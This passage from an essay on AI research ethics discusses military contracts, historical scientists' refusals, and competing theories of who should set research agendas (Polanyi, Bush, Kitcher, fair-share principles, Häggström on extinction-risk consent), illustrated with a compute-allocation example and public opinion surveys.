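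It also led Google to publish a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition. Hassabis told TIME that another reason was that anyone could now download fairly good AI models and use them for anything. He said DeepMind's specialised work for governments would be in areas like cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought DeepMind had a moral duty to help because it was the best in the world.

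The two parts of his answer are consistent if Google gives armies only what they could get elsewhere, plus help with defence. The 2026 agreement is harder to justify this way, because Gemini is not free to download and the military may use it for any lawful purpose.

Employees protested again in 2026, but they gathered only about 1,000 signatures and Google kept the contract. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists employees used to organise, and that layoffs had weakened their position. Employees have less influence when their employer believes it can replace them, including with AI.

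### Is it enough to choose a good use?

Rotblat turned to medicine because he had concluded that even pure research is soon applied, and he wanted to choose how his own work was used. He largely could, since treating patients with radiation does not contribute to building bombs. A developer who improves a general-purpose model for doctors has less control, because the same improvement may also help the model's other users. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan had been proud to work on AI for good and now feared that the military might use that work to harm people.

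The good uses of AI may not make up for the bad ones. MacAskill notes that someone who offsets more carbon than they emit leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. Building AI for both medicine and surveillance is different, because the patients who get a new drug are mostly not the people the police are tracking. When an action harms some people to help others, MacAskill thinks the benefit may have to be much larger than the harm.

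A large benefit can justify releasing a model, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. Suppose a model's medical uses save 1,000 lives a year, while criminals use it to kill ten people. A filter would prevent nine of those deaths but block research that would have saved one life. The developer should still add the filter, because it would save eight more lives overall.

### Acting on conscience without a mandate

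Builders who take responsibility for how others use their work also gain power over those people. At a meeting in March 1939, Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to delay publication. Fermi, the only other physicist there, agreed because, he said, this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. A year later, when Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to deal with secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

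At Asilomar, too, scientists made decisions that affected everyone. Berg defends them by pointing out that they raised the alarm against their own interests and let reporters watch. He also says they did not want others to set the rules. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes three rival views of the meeting: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of research, and an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

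An AI company that acts on conscience can affect far more people than an individual can, because its refusals apply to all its customers at once. It may also come into conflict with an elected government, as Anthropic did. People also disagree about what conscience requires, so one engineer may feel obliged to keep a powerful model secret while another feels obliged to give it to everyone.

A builder who refuses has more power the harder they are to replace. Rotblat's refusal imposed nothing on anybody, because the project went on without him. If only one company can build something, its refusal decides the matter for everyone else. So the refusals that could prevent the most harm are also the hardest to justify as a private choice. But agreeing to build can be an exercise of power too, as when Google's managers signed with the Pentagon without asking the public.

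A company can at least refuse openly and explain its reasons, so voters and lawmakers can challenge them. The physicists of 1940 could not explain theirs in public, because telling people why the carbon result mattered would have helped the Germans.

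## Who ought to decide what AI works on?

When a company agrees or refuses to build something, it chooses for many people who had no say. Long before AI, scientists and politicians were arguing about who should decide the research agenda, meaning which questions receive money, people and now compute. They were arguing mostly because governments had begun to pay for research. Some people would leave the agenda to scientists, while others prefer elected governments, markets, or ordinary citizens who have taken time to study the options.

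### Polanyi's republic of scientists

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, made the classic case for letting scientists decide what to work on. He imagined a group of people trying to finish an enormous jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, hardly any of that person's pieces fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group is only as clever as that person. They finish fastest if they all work in sight of one another, so that whenever somebody places a piece, the rest can look for the next one. Polanyi thought scientists already work like this, by reading one another's results and choosing problems that suit their abilities.

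No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge some work in neighbouring fields. Physicists can judge some chemistry, and chemists can judge some biology, so these overlaps keep standards similar across science. Polanyi wanted funders to use those standards to move money from exhausted fields to those where good work was growing.

Polanyi also thought nobody could steer science towards useful ends. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he concluded, "you cannot shape it." His example was a BBC radio programme in January 1945, when somebody asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what practical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in line with Einstein's equation. Einstein could hardly have been aiming for that forty years earlier.

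The bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi, though, because while he was on the radio, the American government was directing thousands of scientists to build it, and they succeeded. His argument also excluded government and industrial laboratories, where most research on the largest AI models happens. It is more convincing for questions like Erdős's, whose uses nobody can foresee, than for a choice between malaria and advertising.

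Polanyi also cited an attempt to fill gaps in British research. In 1945 a government funding committee asked the Royal Society which subjects universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent universities its findings and highlighted seven recommendations, but this had almost no effect. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices, but one half-hearted exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

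Somebody has to divide up the available compute before researchers can use it to follow their own ideas. Polanyi would have let scientific opinion guide this too. He judged research by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which for him meant accuracy, breadth and intrinsic interest. He did not include the number of people it would help. By these criteria, a drug for a tropical disease, made with familiar chemistry, could score badly even if it saved thousands of lives. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks Polanyi's main conclusions should be more moderate, which seems right.

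### Bush against Kilgore

During the Second World War, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected to how the American government paid for research. Most of the money went to a few large companies and universities, and companies often kept the patents on inventions that taxpayers had funded. Kilgore wanted a national science foundation whose director would answer to the president. The foundation would spread its money around the country and direct some of it towards social needs, and the public would own the patents. He also wanted people from outside science, such as workers and farmers, to have a say in its plans.

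Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran much of the wartime research, agreed that the government should pay but wanted scientists to choose the research. In his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, he proposed a foundation under a part-time board of private citizens who understood science. The board would appoint the director. Congress passed a bill along these lines in 1947, but President Harry Truman vetoed it because it would have handed public money to people not accountable to the public.

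The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, was a compromise. The president appoints its director and board, and scientists review the proposals. Since then, American politicians have mostly decided how much to spend on weapons, health or energy, and scientists have helped choose the projects within each budget.

Kilgore's best argument was that people who pay for research and live with the results should be able to replace whoever directs it. Voters can replace a president but not a professor or Anthropic's founders. But an election is a crude way to set a research agenda, because one vote has to cover taxes, schools and wars as well as science. Nobody who voted in 2024 could have known which problems would be on the Genesis Mission's list. Governments also answer only to their own citizens, so research on a disease that kills people abroad has few advocates.

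### Markets and neglected diseases

Markets can fund work without anyone agreeing on an agenda. Investors risk their own money, which gives them a reason to choose carefully, and they can back ideas that most experts dismiss. DeepMind found investors in 2010, when many academic researchers considered AGI a fringe goal. Polanyi saw markets as another example of people coordinating without a director, using prices instead of published results.

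But how much people will pay depends on how much money they have. Pierre Chirac and Els Torreele reported in The Lancet in 2006 that companies had brought 1,556 new drugs to market between 1975 and 2004. Only 21 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which together caused about 11% of the world's ill health. If drug development had matched that share, about 177 of the new drugs would have been for these diseases.

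Flory and Kitcher (2004), in *Global Health and the Scientific Research Agenda*, propose a fair-share principle to correct this mismatch. Under it, diseases that are about equally easy to make progress on should get research money in proportion to the suffering they cause.

The fair-share principle is a good way to spot gross neglect, but it has gaps. Wang (2025) objects in *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research* that it is applied to one disease at a time and covers only immediate causes. Damp housing, for example, contributes to several lung diseases, but a study of housing wouldn't count as research on any of them. Patients may also need something other than more research. Malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, although effective drugs exist.

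In *Human Rights and Global Health*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes that drug companies still seek profit, but earn it from rewards proportional to a drug's effect on the global burden of disease instead of from high prices under a patent. If a fund paid $100 for each year of healthy life, a drug that added five million healthy years would earn $500 million, however poor the patients were. Somebody would still have to pay into the fund and measure the results, and the scheme would not encourage work in pure mathematics.

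### Kitcher's informed citizens

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, has a more general answer, which he calls well-ordered science. Research is well ordered if its priorities are the ones that informed citizens would choose after an ideal discussion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility* describes the steps:

1. People with different preferences learn about the options, listen to one another and revise their views. They agree on which problems matter and how much.
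2. Impartial experts estimate the chances of solving each problem.
3. A disinterested arbitrator uses this information to draw up several possible agendas.
4. The citizens vote on which agenda best reflects the wishes of the community.

Kitcher uses this hypothetical meeting as a standard for judging funders' actual decisions. He intends it to avoid both the ignorance of voters in an ordinary vote and the narrow interests of a panel of specialists.

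Larroulet Philippi (2018), in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects that nobody can know what these ideal citizens would choose, so the standard can't measure anything. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further, arguing that neither the usual arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own give us a reason to adopt it. These are serious objections to using the ideal for fine distinctions, such as whether cancer should get 30% or 35% of a budget. But we can still use it to identify large failures. It is hard to imagine parents from countries with malaria studying the options and then accepting 21 drugs out of 1,556.

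An AI system could perhaps work out what the ideal citizens would say, but Heidari and Mohseni don't think it should have the final word, even if it knew our values perfectly. A perfect forecast of an election would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from the vote. They welcome AI that gathers people's preferences and proposes agendas, but they want the public to set the goals of research and scientists to choose the methods.

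In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) is enthusiastic about automating research but thinks people are still better at recognising which questions are important and not just solvable. He also warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power. If a company with its own interest in the outcome owns the system that proposes the agenda, citizens need some way to reject the system's advice.

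### Dividing 100 units of compute

The method of choosing what AI works on matters a lot. Suppose 100 units of compute are available for research on cancer, one neglected tropical disease, pure mathematics and AI safety.

**Willingness to pay.** Drug companies have $170 million to spend on cancer. AI companies have $20 million for safety, because unreliable products lose customers. Mathematicians have $8 million, and a charity has $2 million for the tropical disease. The price settles at $2 million a unit, so cancer gets 85 units and the tropical disease gets one.

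**Expert review.** Scientists submit 300 proposals that need one unit each, and reviewers fund the best 100. They fund 35 of the 70 mathematics proposals, which are original and easy to check, along with 48 of the 160 on cancer and 12 of the 50 on safety. Few people study the tropical disease, so it has only 20 proposals, of which reviewers fund five.

In a **majority vote**, 55% of voters pick cancer as their first choice, 30% pick safety, 10% the tropical disease and 5% mathematics. If the winner takes everything, cancer gets all 100 units.

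**Informed deliberation.** Experts tell a citizens' panel that analysing all the useful data would take 30 units for cancer and 20 for the tropical disease. After that, researchers would have to wait for laboratory experiments. The arbitrator therefore gives the two diseases 50 units in every draft agenda and divides the other 50 in different ways. The panel votes to give 40 of the remaining units to safety and 10 to mathematics.

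| Method | Cancer | Tropical disease | Mathematics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 85 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Expert review | 48 | 5 | 35 | 12 |
| Majority vote, winner takes all | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same votes, shared in proportion | 55 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Informed deliberation | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

The drug companies buy 85 units because each company repeats work its rivals are doing. If they shared their results, 30 would be enough. The expert reviewers also allocate too much to cancer, since they judge proposals one by one and nobody adds up the total. The two voting rules produce very different results from the same votes, so whoever writes the rules has a good deal of power.

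The example makes deliberation look good because it assumes that the experts are right and the panel listens to them. If cancer researchers had convinced the panel that they could use 90 units, the result would have been much closer to the majority vote. The result also depends on who is on the panel. A panel drawn only from rich countries might well have given less to the tropical disease.

### Who may gamble with everyone's life?

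If cancer gets ten units too many, somebody can correct the mistake next year. Olle Häggström, the critic of Bostrom's timing paper, argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that a risk of human extinction needs a different kind of permission. He imagines a taxi driver at a drawbridge that has started to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asked, whereas Häggström says AI companies have asked almost nobody.

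The first atomic test, in 1945, is a precedent for a handful of people accepting a risk for everybody without asking them. Beforehand, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though their report called for more work. The test went ahead, and they turned out to be right.

Häggström wants collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't ask for each person's individual consent, which would give everyone a veto and block almost any large project. The least he would accept is the solid majority of humanity that he later asked for when criticising Bostrom.

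Consent would also have to cover more than one product at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström points out that if companies accepted a 2% risk with each new model, the risks would add up. Humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 such releases.

One objection is that nobody can collect this consent. A 60% majority of the world's nearly six billion adults would be about 3.5 billion people, more than five times as many as voted in India's 2024 general election, the largest in history. Many people live under governments that don't hold free elections, and children and future generations can't vote. A survey of a few thousand people in every country could estimate what the majority wants, but by Heidari and Mohseni's reasoning an estimate is not consent. A treaty between governments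 is probably the nearest practical substitute, though it would be only as democratic as the governments that signed it.

The other objection is that delay also harms people who were never asked, a point central to Bostrom's timing model. Some of the people who died while the world organised a vote would gladly have taken the risk. A 60% threshold also favours waiting, because if 55% of people wanted to go ahead, the other 45% would get their way.

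This bias can be justified when a mistake would be permanent. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitution, for a similar reason. Nobody can reverse an extinction, whereas voters can end a pointless delay, although too late for people who died in the meantime. So Häggström's argument is persuasive for systems that carry a real risk of killing everyone. It doesn't apply to AlphaFold or to most uses of AI in science. People who doubt that today's models carry such a risk will also want evidence before they accept a worldwide vote on the next one.

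### What the public says it wants

Surveys are a cheap way to ask people what AI should do, though people mostly answer with their first thoughts. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36%, and 23% chose technological progress. If people had chosen at random, about 18% would have picked each item.

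Support is weaker when people don't have to pick a favourite. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Pew asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. For developing new medicines, 31% said a big role, 35% a small one and 18% none. Support was slightly higher for weather forecasting. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% wanted AI to have some role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

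Most Americans expect AI to benefit medical research. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 American adults how AI would affect "medical research and discoveries" over the next ten years. 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. For the US economy, only 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. Americans are warier of military uses. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on a March survey of 2,500 adults, found some scepticism about the armed forces using AI even to analyse intelligence.

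Enthusiasm for cures has not made people want faster AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

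These answers are consistent if people want the medicines and don't believe the medicines depend on the present pace. But many may not have considered whether the two conflict, because none of these questions required them to choose. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept a cure for Alzheimer's five years later in return for more safety testing, or whether a company should use scarce compute for research on cancer or malaria. They could also ask people outside the United States, especially in countries where malaria is common.

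Americans disagree about who should decide, but few want AI companies to. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The federal government and international bodies each had the trust of 20%, and independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. Letting AI decide would be unpopular too. In Pew's 2025 survey, 60% said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country.

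### What public involvement has changed

Patients in Britain already help set research agendas. The James Lind Alliance, founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. They collect suggestions, remove questions that research has already answered and settle the final ranking in a workshop. This is fairly close to Kitcher's procedure, on a small scale.

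The results differ from what the market produces. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments on these lists with those in registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that the groups wanted researchers to study, 37% of those in trials without a commercial sponsor and 86% of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians were more interested in treatments such as physiotherapy, psychological support and training. Public funders have since paid for research on questions from the lists, so the method has changed what scientists study, but it gives patients no influence over how AI companies use their compute.

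Citizens' assemblies consider larger questions. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear from experts before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Parliament had asked for the advice, and the government could put it to a vote. In 2024, Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends to discuss AI. They gave politicians recommendations but had no budget or computers to allocate, and no AI company appears to have changed its plans as a result.

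AI companies have invited the public to help write the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public's principles overlapped with the company's own by about half. The researchers trained a small model on each set. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to the rules for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI compared its own rules with the views of about 1,000 people from around the world and revised parts of the rules as a result.

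These exercises changed how a model behaves, but the companies gave up no control over their research agendas. Participants could say that a chatbot should treat disabled people with respect, but not that the company should train a model for malaria before its next coding agent, or that it should train no new model at all. The exercises still have some value, since so many people use these systems.

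Publicly funded computing has changed what people build. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, a language model trained on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. It covered 46 languages, including several African ones that companies had largely ignored. Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, an open model released in 2025 that covers over 1,000 languages. In the United States, a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, has offered computing time to university researchers since January 2024.

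Even when the public owns the machines, experts usually choose the projects by reviewing scientists' applications for time, much as Bush wanted. A government could give citizens more say without asking them to judge technical details. It could reserve a tenth of a public supercomputer's time for questions chosen by panels like the James Lind Alliance's, and let reviewers pick the best projects on those questions. This would cost little and would follow Heidari and Mohseni's division between goals and methods. It wouldn't affect the largest models, because companies own the machines that train them. To influence those models, citizens would need their governments to regulate the companies or pay for much larger public machines.
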